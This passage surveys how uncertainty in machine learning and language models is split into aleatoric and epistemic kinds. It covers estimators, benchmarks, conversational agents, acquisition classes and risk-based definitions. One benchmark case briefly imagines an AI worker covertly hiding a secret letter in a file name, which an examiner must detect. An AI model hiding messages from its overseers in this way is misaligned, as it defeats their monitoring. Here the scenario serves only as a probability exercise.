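Semantic entropy can also be high when a model has no epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues' dataset includes a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen). They estimate the true probabilities of these answers at 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that reproduced these probabilities perfectly would have a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits, more than the model that was unsure about Canberra.

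Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Semantic Energy* says that it reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, while Tomov and colleagues group it with methods typically used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Each description fits some questions. If a question has a single right answer, any spread in a model's answers comes from missing knowledge, but if it has several, the spread may be entirely appropriate.

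### Looking for missing knowledge

To isolate epistemic uncertainty, a method needs more information than a single distribution of answers provides, such as how the model reacts to a suggested answer. In the biased-coin example, one head raised the forecast from 0.5 to 0.82, but a forecaster who knew the coin was fair would have stayed at 0.5.

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024 with a method called iterative prompting. They ask a model a question, add its answer to the prompt, and ask again. If the model's distribution of answers matches the true one, an earlier answer should not affect the next. The more the earlier answers shift the later ones, the higher the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

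The method assumes that a model treats its earlier answers as evidence, and does so only when it lacks knowledge. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, write that the reported gains are mainly on questions with several right answers, and that the method helps little on ordinary single-answer questions.

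Ahdritz and colleagues tried a similar test on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. They used a larger model as a proxy for the truth when labelling a small model's uncertainty. When the small model was unsure of the next token, they labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was almost certain and aleatoric if the larger model was also unsure.

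They then repeated the passage in the prompt, inserted one of the small model's own guesses after the first copy, and checked how readily the model adopted that guess. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this test separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy alone. But in one setup, removing the marker between the two copies reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56, and with Pythia, another family of models, the test did no better than entropy.

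Reading the small model's activations worked much better. Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the large model would be confident. They used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, and compared only tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure. The probes had an AUROC of 0.94 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with a 65-billion-parameter one, while the best threshold on the small model's entropy scored 0.54. Without further training, the probes scored 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary debates and a question-and-answer site.

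So the small model's activations contain information about what is knowable that is missing from its overall uncertainty. But the high figures come from an easier version of the task that leaves out tokens on which the large model was moderately unsure. Including them lowered the accuracy for the larger pair of models from 85 to about 75 per cent. More importantly, the labels count all of the large model's uncertainty as chance. A probe trained on them learns to predict when a larger model would be confident. This helps in deciding whether to consult one, but the probe can't detect ignorance that the two models share.

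Comparing different models is another option. Hamidieh and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They measured how similar a model's answers are to each other and to the other models' answers. The aleatoric score is 1 minus the first similarity, the total is 1 minus the second, and the epistemic score is the total minus the aleatoric score. Suppose identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0. If a model always answers "Sydney" and the others give that answer one time in five, the aleatoric score is 0 and the total is 0.8, so the epistemic score is 0.8.

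They tested the scores on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. On every task, the total score was on average better than the aleatoric score at identifying wrong answers when both used ten sampled answers. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. For GPT-4o, an older commercial model, the AUROC on short factual questions rose from 0.59 to 0.70. The epistemic score was most useful among answers that a model repeated consistently.

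But on seven of the ten tasks, the epistemic score alone was worse than the aleatoric score for deciding which answers to withhold. It also depends on models rarely making the same mistake and on correct answers resembling each other. It was weakest on summaries, where models can give different answers that are all correct.

The arithmetic doesn't isolate missing knowledge either. If a model answers "Canberra" six times in ten and "Sydney" four times, and the other models always answer "Canberra", its aleatoric score is 0.48 and its total is 0.40. Its epistemic score is then −0.08, although it is uncertain about a question that the others always answer correctly. The method improves error detection, but that doesn't show that it separates the two uncertainties.

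### Questions with known answer probabilities

Most tests of these methods use questions with a single right answer, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and any sign of uncertainty points to missing knowledge. Tomov and colleagues proved that high entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't be giving the right answer a high probability. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model is rarely confident and wrong. Neither relationship holds when a question has several right answers.

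They then built a test in which the answer probabilities are approximately known. They extended two existing question sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, by counting how often each possible answer appears in Wikipedia in connection with the question's subject. For one question, the answers heat, fuel and oxygen had counts of 31, 32 and 25. The counts provided true distributions for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions. Their score is the probability that an estimator correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance level, as with AUROC. The ranges below cover six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

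| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA) | Several answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probes | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble was the most consistent method on TriviaQA but performed at chance on MAQA. Iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, did about as well as semantic entropy. The estimators performed worse as the true probabilities became more evenly spread, and on the most ambiguous questions many of them gave higher scores where the models' epistemic uncertainty was lower. This makes sense for entropy, because on such questions a model that spreads its answers widely is closer to the truth than one that concentrates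 them on a single answer.

The decline is large and consistent, but part of it may come from how the test defines epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model has learned all three components of the fire triangle and, when asked for one, answers "heat" 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. Every answer is correct, yet its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is 1.28 bits, because its probabilities differ from Wikipedia's. Developers often train chat models to answer consistently, so such uneven probabilities are likely to be common. Tomov and colleagues checked that other text collections give similar frequencies to Wikipedia's, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown a language model with unlimited data would reproduce them.

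*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using invented cases whose probabilities follow from explicit rules. In one, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at a certain position in a file name, and the prior probability that it did is 0.5. The model judging the case sees the file name and a range of *m* letters that includes the secret one. The letter at that position always falls in the range if the worker hid the secret letter there, and otherwise does so with probability *m*/26. When it does, the probability that the worker hid the letter is therefore 1/(1 + *m*/26). This is 0.96 if the model knows the exact letter and 0.76 if it knows only a range of eight.

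Because the true probability is known, Dai and colleagues can measure a model's avoidable error separately from the uncertainty that the available information leaves. They compared 16 models on this case and two others, about peer review and loan defaults. In the peer-review case, 50 worked examples lowered avoidable error from 0.248 to 0.203 nats for Jev, a model built for estimating probabilities, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 nats for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model. The separation is exact here, but an examiner needs to know the rules to make it and cannot get it from the models' outputs alone.

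### What a second outcome adds

Real-world learners usually see only one outcome per case, which can be too little to tell chance from ignorance. For example, a learner might know nothing about the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The answers might be fixed, with half of them yes, or a coin toss might decide the answer each time someone asks. One answer per question gives about 50 yeses either way. With two independent answers per question, the pairs always agree if the answers are fixed, but agree only about half the time if coin tosses decide them.

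*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) turns this into a training method for regression. Its model could not distinguish the two uncertainties when trained on one outcome per input. With two outcomes per input, the model learns to predict the second from the input and the first. If the model's predictions matched the true distribution, seeing the first outcome would not change its prediction of the second, so any dependence between its predictions for the two outcomes indicates epistemic uncertainty. In tests on artificial data, the epistemic estimate stayed the same when the noise increased threefold, although the epistemic and aleatoric estimates may still be strongly correlated far from the training data.

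Two outcomes give little information about each case, since the share of yeses can only be 0, one half or 1. Dai and colleagues tested how much additional outcomes help. With few outcomes per case, a method could predict the observed shares well and still be substantially wrong about the true probabilities. This discrepancy shrank as they added outcomes. Repeated outcomes are hard to obtain in practice because, for example, a given loan has only one outcome, default or no default. Outcomes from similar cases can be used instead if one assumes that similar inputs have similar probabilities. The two most accurate methods in tests by Wizgall and colleagues were based on Gaussian processes, which build in an assumption of this kind.

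The proven limits therefore depend on the information a method uses. A method can't measure how much of the spread in answers comes from ignorance if it has only a single distribution of answers, or only one outcome per case and no further assumptions. No result here rules out separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with repeated outcomes, justified assumptions about similar cases, or a better-informed model for comparison, but the evidence shows that doing so is difficult and often inaccurate, especially on questions with several right answers.

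## What happens to the split when an agent can ask questions?

In most of the examples so far, the predictor has to work with the input it receives, but an agent in a conversation can ask for more. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this makes the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" unusable, and would even if researchers agreed on the definitions and could estimate both quantities well.

The paper treats the conversation up to time *t* as one string of text, *x*ₜ, and assumes that the user's question and the true distribution of its answers stay the same as the text grows. In an example from elsewhere in the paper, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, though the date varies by country. If the agent knows all the release dates, and half of the people who type these words mean Britain and the other half Japan, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about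 the answer.

That bit looks aleatoric given only the words so far. Even the best possible predictor would give each date a probability of one half, because nothing in *x*ₜ indicates the country. A follow-up question would lower the uncertainty, but only by replacing *x*ₜ with a longer conversation. The uncertainty at *x*ₜ would not change, so on this reading the reduction is a "paradoxical illusion".

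But the agent can ask which country the user means, or look up where the user lives. The uncertainty at *x*ₜ is therefore reducible, which makes it epistemic by the textbook definition, even though the conversation so far is the same.

Suppose the user is copying the question from a quiz sheet and replies that it doesn't name a country. The agent still has 1 bit of uncertainty, which looks aleatoric again because the agent has nothing more to ask. If the agent then thinks of asking who wrote the quiz, the uncertainty looks epistemic again.

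### The engineers' version

Engineers noticed such changes long before chatbots. Michael Faber's *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis* (2005) explains that an uncertainty may change type over time or with the scale of the model. *Dealing with uncertainties in modelling, prediction, and decision-making* (Narasimhan, Faber and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with the choice of how high to build a dike. Next year's highest water level is uncertain partly because water levels vary naturally, and partly because the engineers have an imperfect model and few past records. Once the year is over, someone can look up the highest level, so any remaining uncertainty about it is purely epistemic. The uncertainty about the coin under the hand in the first section changed type in the same way.

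Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen built on Faber's reasoning, and Kirchhof and colleagues adapt their version to chatbots. Uncertainty counts as epistemic while the agent is still asking questions and as aleatoric once it decides to stop. If the agent later finds another question to ask, the aleatoric uncertainty "'transforms' into epistemic uncertainty". Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label is a subjective choice that tells others which uncertainty a modeller will try to reduce. Fauriat's *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly calls the labels "functional rather than metaphysical".

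However, the uncertainty changes type for different reasons in the dike and chatbot examples. In the dike example, the world changed because the water reached its highest level, whereas an agent that stops asking questions changes only its plans. The Harry Potter user had a country in mind before typing, so by the reasoning in the dike example, the uncertainty was epistemic from the start.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also give a reason to think that the labels reflect more than intentions. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that a modeller who mislabels the uncertainty may miss this. Suppose the user asks for the release dates of the first two films, and the agent assumes Britain for both. If the user is equally likely to have meant Japan, the probability that both answers are wrong is one half, because one wrong assumption makes both wrong.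 If a separate coin toss had decided which date was right for each film, the probability would be one quarter. This difference doesn't depend on whether the agent intends to ask anything.

### Does the argument show a contradiction?

The two main readings of the Harry Potter question condition on different information. Let *Y* be the correct date and *A* the user's reply to a question about the country. The entropy of *Y* given the words so far, H(*Y* | *x*ₜ), is 1 bit. If the user always knows the country, the entropy given both the words and the reply, H(*Y* | *x*ₜ, *A*), is 0. At the same point in the conversation, the first value applies to an agent that must answer now and the second to an agent that may ask first.

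Intermediate cases work the same way. If eight users in ten know the country, and "I don't know" gives no hint about it, asking reduces the expected uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.2 bits. To calculate this, the agent needs to know how likely users are to have the answer, but it doesn't need to classify the original bit as aleatoric or epistemic.

A chatbot's possible inputs are all strings up to some length, and this set stays the same throughout a conversation while the particular string changes. Kirchhof and colleagues use this fact to answer the objection that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" change only because the set of possible inputs does. That explanation works when a statistician adds a column to a table of data, because the new column changes the set of possible inputs, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already made the labels depend on the setting, which includes the inputs.

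This blocks the reply as it stands, but it doesn't produce a contradiction. If aleatoric uncertainty is defined as the spread of outcomes for a given input, then with the setting fixed, each string has a single value. The original request has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, and the conversation that includes the word "Britain" has 0. The further claim that this uncertainty is irreducible fails, since an agent that can obtain a more informative string can reduce it.

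The argument therefore undermines the textbook definition, which treats "due to chance" and "irreducible" as the same thing. It doesn't show that either idea is incoherent on its own. Defenders of the distinction begin repairing the definition by pointing out that calling uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic requires stating what information is fixed.

In the least convincing version of the split, uncertainty becomes aleatoric when the agent stops asking. An agent might stop to avoid annoying the user, even though a one-word answer could have removed the uncertainty. Calling that uncertainty irreducible would hide the fact that it remains because the agent chose not to ask.

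### More data that never help

Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful while a model is being trained, particularly in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that "reducible" is ambiguous in that setting too.

Young's main example uses an ordinary fair coin and the trick coin from the second section, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The learner has to predict a toss of the trick coin, but all its training data are tosses of the fair coin.

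As before, the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the trick coin, and the standard formula counts all of it as epistemic. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however many times the learner tosses the fair coin, because the results are independent of which trick coin is in play. A single toss of the trick coin reduces it to 0.

From this example, Young proves that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy two common commitments at once:

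- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term in the standard formula.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that disappears with more training data.

The whole bit is epistemic by the first. None of it is epistemic by the second, so it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term in the formula is 0.

One could object that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young replies that this gives up the second commitment as stated, because one must now specify which data. If any observation is allowed, the two commitments no longer conflict. Young adds that researchers' practices often depend on the narrower meaning, whatever definition they would give if asked. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples of the same kind. Researchers check new estimators by showing that the epistemic estimate falls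 as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this decline built into its formula.

Young's contribution is a proof that the common measure and the common definition can't both be right. Young doesn't claim to be the first to separate the source of an uncertainty from whether it can be reduced, and credits earlier work, including Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's, with related observations.

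The example is extreme because the training data contain no tosses of the trick coin. If they contain even a small share, the uncertainty eventually disappears, but this can take a long time. Suppose one training toss in a thousand is of the trick coin. The expected uncertainty after *n* tosses is 0.999ⁿ bits, because it stays at 1 bit until the first toss of the trick coin and then falls to zero. It is 0.90 bits after 100 tosses, 0.37 after 1,000 and almost nothing after 10,000. A team that can collect only 100 examples is hardly better off than one whose data are all irrelevant.

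### Acquisition classes

Young's solution is to specify how the learner may gather more observations. An acquisition plan is a policy for gathering them, and an acquisition class is the set of available plans, which always includes gathering nothing. A class's irreducible epistemic uncertainty is the lowest expected mutual information that any plan in the class can reach or approach. Adding plans to the class can lower this value but never raise it.

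Epistemic uncertainty then has two parts. More data from the training source would remove the part Young calls sample-reducible, but only a different source would remove the part Young calls mechanism-reducible. Aleatoric uncertainty is a third kind, which would remain even if the learner knew the hidden fact. The table applies this division to coins from earlier sections. The biased coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but the learner doesn't know which side. In each case, the wider class allows the learner to toss the coin in question.

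| Coin to predict | Source of training data | Aleatoric (bits) | Sample-reducible (bits) | Mechanism-reducible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fair coin | Any | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trick coin | Another, fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Biased coin | The same coin | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Biased coin | Another, fair coin | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |

The standard formula gives the same split for the last two rows, but collecting more training data would help a team in only one case, by letting it learn the bias. According to Young, a team can't tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more data or different data.

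An observation can also raise the epistemic term. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups, and the learner has to predict the second. The hidden variable in the formula is the first coin. The coins are independent, so knowing the first wouldn't help, and the 1 bit of uncertainty about the second is all aleatoric. Then someone truthfully reports whether the coins match. The learner's forecast stays the same, because the second coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. But anyone who also saw the first coin could now deduce the second, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

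Young found a milder version of this effect in simulations with Gaussian processes, a family of random functions. All the data came from a region where observations could not identify the hidden variable. As the number of observations rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic term for a prediction outside that region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Such data don't make the forecast worse, although Young describes them as harmful. More data can't increase total uncertainty on average, so the aleatoric term must have fallen by at least as much as the epistemic term rose.

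A statistically significant fall in the epistemic term shows that more data of the same kind can help, because the term can't fall if the data carry no information about the hidden variable. This test gave the right result in all 20 of Young's trials, half of them on problems where more data helped. It can't show that more data won't help, because a term that seems level may be falling very slowly. It also requires an accurate value for the epistemic term, which researchers can calculate in simulations but rarely in practice.

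### What ensembles measure

Disagreement within an ensemble is the usual substitute for that value. Young identifies two conditions under which this disagreement depends on how the networks were trained and not on how much there is to learn.

Networks can agree with one another even when they are all uncertain. Suppose researchers train several networks on many simulated problems. Each problem has its own biased coin, and half of these coins favour heads while half favour tails. The networks see only tosses of an unrelated fair coin before they must predict a toss of the biased one. The best forecast in every problem is a one-half chance of heads, and with enough training every network learns to give it. The networks then agree perfectly, although none has any information about which way the coin is biased.

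Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (the 0.531 bits in the table). Early in training, the ensemble's estimate was 0.231 nats, which reflected the networks' random starting weights. By the end, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats. Training improved the networks' forecasts but made their disagreement a worse measure of epistemic uncertainty.

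Under the other condition, the ensemble's disagreement can take almost any value. A linear model with more weights than training examples can fit those examples perfectly in many ways. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that affect the fit and leaves them at their random starting values in all others. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is therefore proportional to α², where α is the spread of the starting weights. The correct Bayesian variance is proportional to τ², where τ is the spread of weights the modeller considered plausible before seeing data. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance is four times the correct value if α is twice τ, and a quarter of it if α is half of τ.

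In experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the ensembles' variance matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent. The variance equalled the true value only when the two spreads were equal.

Practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two idealised conditions. The results show that low disagreement can't prove there is nothing left to learn, but they don't show that disagreement is always uninformative. In the regression tests by Wizgall and colleagues, disagreement tracked the true spread of plausible functions to some extent.

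### From coins to users

Young doesn't discuss conversations, so applying these results to them is an inference, but the structure is similar. The hidden fact is what this user meant, and the training data are other people's texts. Asking the user corresponds to tossing the trick coin. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly write that a larger knowledge base can't "train away" this uncertainty, because it arises from what the user left out.

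Training data can still help, because they can show what most people mean by a phrase. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about the film mean the same country, but the agent doesn't yet know which. It starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Records of what earlier users meant would reveal the more common country and remove 0.531 bits. The other 0.469 bits are uncertainty about what this particular user means. Once the agent knows the proportions, more records of other users won't reduce that uncertainty, but a single reply from this user could remove it.

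These are the same figures as for the biased coin, but the coin's 0.469 bits were aleatoric because nobody had tossed it yet, whereas this user already has a country in mind. The standard formula counts the 0.469 bits as aleatoric if the hidden variable covers only the proportions among users, and as epistemic if it also includes what this user means. Young's proof takes the hidden variable as given, but in a conversation someone has to choose it, and that choice determines whether the formula treats an unclear request as noise or as something to find out.

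The acquisition class also has to match what the agent can do.

| What the agent doesn't know | More training data of the same kind | A search | A question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release date of a film that its training data rarely mention | Helps | Helps | Rarely helps |
| Which country this user means | Shows only what most users mean | Helps if a record of the user's location exists | Helps if the user knows |
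| The result of a fair coin toss tomorrow | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

This scheme also covers the user with the quiz sheet. Asking the user fails because they don't know which country the quiz means, so the uncertainty is irreducible for a class that contains only questions to that user. It would be reducible for a class that also included a message to the quiz's author. In Young's terms, the uncertainty is epistemic in both cases, provided that the author had a country in mind, because anyone who knew that country could give the right date.

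Ensemble disagreement probably disappears here too. If several well-trained language models have all learned that users are evenly split between Britain and Japan, they will all give each date a probability of one half, and the standard formula will count the full bit as aleatoric, as it did for the two models that knew no Swahili. The forecasts will also be perfectly calibrated, because each date is correct half the time. Young makes the same point about any predictor that has reached the limit of its data. The agent could find out which date is correct by asking one question, but neither ensemble disagreement nor calibration would reveal this.

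The agent also has to consider that a country might be missing. Fauriat observes that anything left out of an analysis doesn't widen its error bars, because it "does not appear at all". An agent that assumes everyone means Britain has zero entropy over the release date, so its uncertainty score gives it no reason to ask which country the user means.

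## Can the distinction be repaired, or should it be replaced?

Researchers have answered the critics in two ways. Some keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but define them relative to a stated set of information. Others drop both terms and describe uncertainty in terms of the decision at stake and future data.

### Keeping the labels

The most explicit defence of the distinction is *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*, a May 2026 preprint by Yusuf Sale, Eyke Hüllermeier, Nikita Kotelevskii and Maxim Panov. Alamri and colleagues quote its claim that the distinction's alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". According to *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026), which Kotelevskii and Panov also co-wrote, the preprint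 makes the distinction depend on the information available in a given setting. That information includes the features in the input and whether a user can clarify an ambiguous prompt.

The claim about mathematical frameworks explains some of the failures. A single language model has zero mutual information however little it knows, which is clearly a fault in the formula. But for the straight line fitted to curved data, two definitions give aleatoric uncertainties of 0.099 and 0.01, even though every quantity is known exactly. A better formula wouldn't settle which of these quantities "aleatoric" should mean. The argument about the Harry Potter release date doesn't depend on a formula either, because it is an objection to the word "irreducible". Answering it requires the defence's other claim, that the labels are relative to the available information.

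In 2019, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already made the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on the features and the model class. Heiss and colleagues likewise accept that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and describe this as reformulating the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the coin toss. Someone who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty even in this standard example is aleatoric only within a chosen model of analysis.

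Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, illustrate the modeller's choice with a forecast of how a pendulum will move after a person lets it go. If the modeller treats the starting angle as a fixed quantity measured imperfectly, the uncertainty about it is epistemic and a better sensor could reduce it. If the modeller treats the angle as one draw from the natural variation in how people let go, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The first description suits a forecast of this particular swing, and the second suits a forecast of swings in general. Sale and colleagues therefore require anyone who uses the labels to state the task, the quantity of interest and the modelling assumptions first.

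Sale and colleagues keep the labels mainly because the two kinds of uncertainty can require different actions. Someone controlling a machine can reduce epistemic uncertainty by acting on the machine and observing how it responds, but has to allow for aleatoric uncertainty because no such experiment removes it. They call the distinction essential for some tasks of this sort, but don't claim that every task needs it.

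They also recognise epistemic uncertainty that observation can't remove. Sensors may be unable to distinguish some states of a system however long they run, and data can't correct a model whose basic form is wrong. In their usage, "epistemic" means that there is a fact to be known, whether or not anyone can find it out. Young also concluded that these are separate matters.

Sale and colleagues report another of the preprint's arguments, that an ordinary probability distribution expresses only aleatoric uncertainty. On this view, a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin shouldn't simply give heads a probability of 50 per cent, as one who knows the coin is fair would. The forecaster could instead give a range of probabilities, such as 10 to 90 per cent, or a distribution over possible probabilities.

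Sale and colleagues limit this argument to cases where the truth is itself a probability. If the truth is a single fixed quantity, such as the pendulum's starting angle, one distribution is enough to express the modeller's beliefs about it. The release date a particular user wants is also fixed, so an agent's even odds on two dates can express ignorance without a second layer of probabilities.

### Bayes risk and excess risk

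The relative version of the distinction has an exact form based on risk, meaning expected loss. Let *p* be the true probabilities of the answers given the input, and *q* the probabilities that the model states. Then:

**expected loss of the model = Bayes risk + excess risk**

A forecaster who states the true probabilities *p* incurs only the Bayes risk, and the excess risk is the model's expected loss beyond that. Vashurin and colleagues, following a 2025 paper by Kotelevskii and co-authors, call the Bayes risk aleatoric and the excess risk epistemic. They use loss functions for which no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, so the excess risk is never negative.

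Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and a model predicts 0.7. With logarithmic loss, the model's expected loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3, or 0.637 bits. The Bayes risk is 0.469 bits, which leaves an excess risk of 0.168 bits. With squared loss, the expected loss is 0.13, the sum of a Bayes risk of 0.09 and an excess risk of 0.04, which is the square of the model's error of 0.2.

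Improving the model lowers the excess risk but leaves the Bayes risk unchanged, so Vashurin and colleagues call uncertainty reducible if a better predictor could remove it while the input stays the same. For the film question, an agent that gives each of the two dates a probability of one half has no excess risk. The Bayes risk is 1 bit, and it falls to 0 only when the input includes the user's reply. Vashurin and colleagues use this difference to define a third kind of uncertainty for unclear requests.

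This version also removes the ambiguity about how to classify the 0.089 that comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. The ideal forecaster can use any function, so the 0.089 is excess risk and counts as epistemic.

Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows *p*, so the excess risk has to be estimated. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls the excess risk regret and explains how the standard measures estimate it. A Bayesian learner can calculate what the regret would be if a given candidate model were the true one, and then average this over all its candidates. The average is the mutual information under logarithmic loss and the variance of the models' predictions under squared loss.

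When the learner knows that a coin favours one side nine to one but not which side, it forecasts one half. Its regret is 0.531 bits whichever side the coin favours, and the mutual information, also 0.531 bits, estimates that regret exactly. If the coin is actually fair, a possibility the learner never considered, the same forecast is perfect and the regret is 0, but the mutual information is still 0.531 bits. This kind of error supports the defenders, because the estimate is wrong but the quantity it is meant to estimate is still well defined.

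The risk-based version calls excess risk "reducible", but the available data may not reduce it. In Young's example, where all the training data are tosses of the wrong coin, the excess risk is 1 bit, and no amount of that data will lower it. Excess risk measures the gap between a forecaster and an ideal one. To know how much of that gap a team can close, one also has to state the acquisition class.

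### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend replacing the two labels altogether. They start from a decision that somebody has to make without knowing some quantity *z*. A loss function ℓ(*a*, *z*) states how bad it is to take action *a* when the quantity turns out to be *z*. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss according to the decision-maker's current beliefs, and the uncertainty in those beliefs is the expected loss of that best action:

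uncertainty = minₐ E[ℓ(*a*, *z*)]

The familiar measures follow from particular choices of loss. Suppose the action is to state a single number, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss of stating *a* is

E[(*a* − *z*)²] = variance of *z* + (*a* − mean of *z*)²

The last term is zero when *a* is the mean, so the best action is to state the mean, and the remaining uncertainty is the variance.

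Now suppose the action is to state a probability for each outcome, and the loss is logarithmic. If the forecaster believes *p* and states *a*, the expected loss is

−Σ *p* log *a* = entropy of *p* + Kullback–Leibler divergence of *a* from *p*

The divergence is zero only when *a* equals *p*, so the best action is to state one's actual beliefs, which leaves the entropy as the uncertainty.

Two people with the same beliefs may therefore need different measures of uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a disease. Missing the disease has a loss of 50 and unnecessary treatment a loss of 1. Treating is the best action whether the probability of disease is 10 per cent or 50 per cent. The entropy is higher at 50 per cent (1 bit, compared with 0.469 bits at 10 per cent), but the expected loss from treating is lower (0.5, compared with 0.9).

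Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducibility by comparing current uncertainty with the uncertainty expected after more data. The comparison requires a loss function, a learning method that turns data into forecasts, and a policy for gathering the data. The policy plays much the same role as Young's acquisition class. The table applies their definition, with logarithmic loss, to the coin that favours an unknown side nine to one.

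| Further data | Expected uncertainty about the next toss (bits) | Expected reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of tosses of an unrelated coin | 1 | 0 |
| One toss of this coin | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| Two tosses of this coin | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| Unlimited tosses of this coin | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The mutual information of 0.531 bits matches only the last row. One toss also gives 0.531 bits of information about the coin's bias, as calculated earlier, but it improves the next forecast by only 0.320 bits.

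Since real projects never have unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend focusing less on the final split and more on the reduction in uncertainty expected from a realistic amount of data. Their definition also applies to any learning method, whereas the standard formula requires a set of weighted models and exact Bayesian updating.

### Seven quantities under two labels

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for abandoning the labels because researchers have attached too many quantities to them. They trace much of the confusion to the influential papers of 2016 and 2017, including Kendall and Gal's. They define the irreducible part of a model's uncertainty as the entropy its forecast would still have after unlimited data, and the reducible part as the drop from its current entropy to that level. Under each label, the table lists the corresponding quantity first, followed by the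 quantities people confuse with it.

| Label | Quantity | Why it can differ from the first one listed |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the model's forecast after unlimited data | |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the training data | The model's beliefs need not match that process |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the data used to evaluate the model | The model's beliefs need not match these data either |
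| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the current candidate models | With limited data, it is only an estimate |
| Epistemic | Fall in the forecast's entropy after unlimited data | |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the beliefs about the model's parameters | Different parameters can give the same predictions |
| Epistemic | Mutual information between the outcome and the parameters | With limited data, it is only an estimate |

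The differences can be large. For example, many settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same predictions, and uncertainty about which of these settings is right does not affect any prediction.

Defenders of the labels could reply that this shows only careless usage, and that anyone may pick one quantity for each label and keep to it, as the risk-based version does. In practice, though, readers still have to find out which quantity "epistemic" refers to in each paper, and a method designed for one quantity may be tested against another.

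### How far the mutual-information score can miss

The last row of the table, the standard epistemic measure, estimates how far a learner's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely. The mutual information for the next toss is then 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the next toss by a full bit if the coin has two heads, and not at all if it is fair. The mutual information is the correct average over all the coins the learner considers possible, but it can be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

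The score can even predict a change in the wrong direction. After one toss that lands heads, this learner gives heads a probability of two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The mutual information is 0.197 bits, so the score predicts that the entropy will fall by that amount. But if the coin is fair, further tosses will bring the forecast back to one half and raise the entropy by 0.082 bits, to 1 bit.

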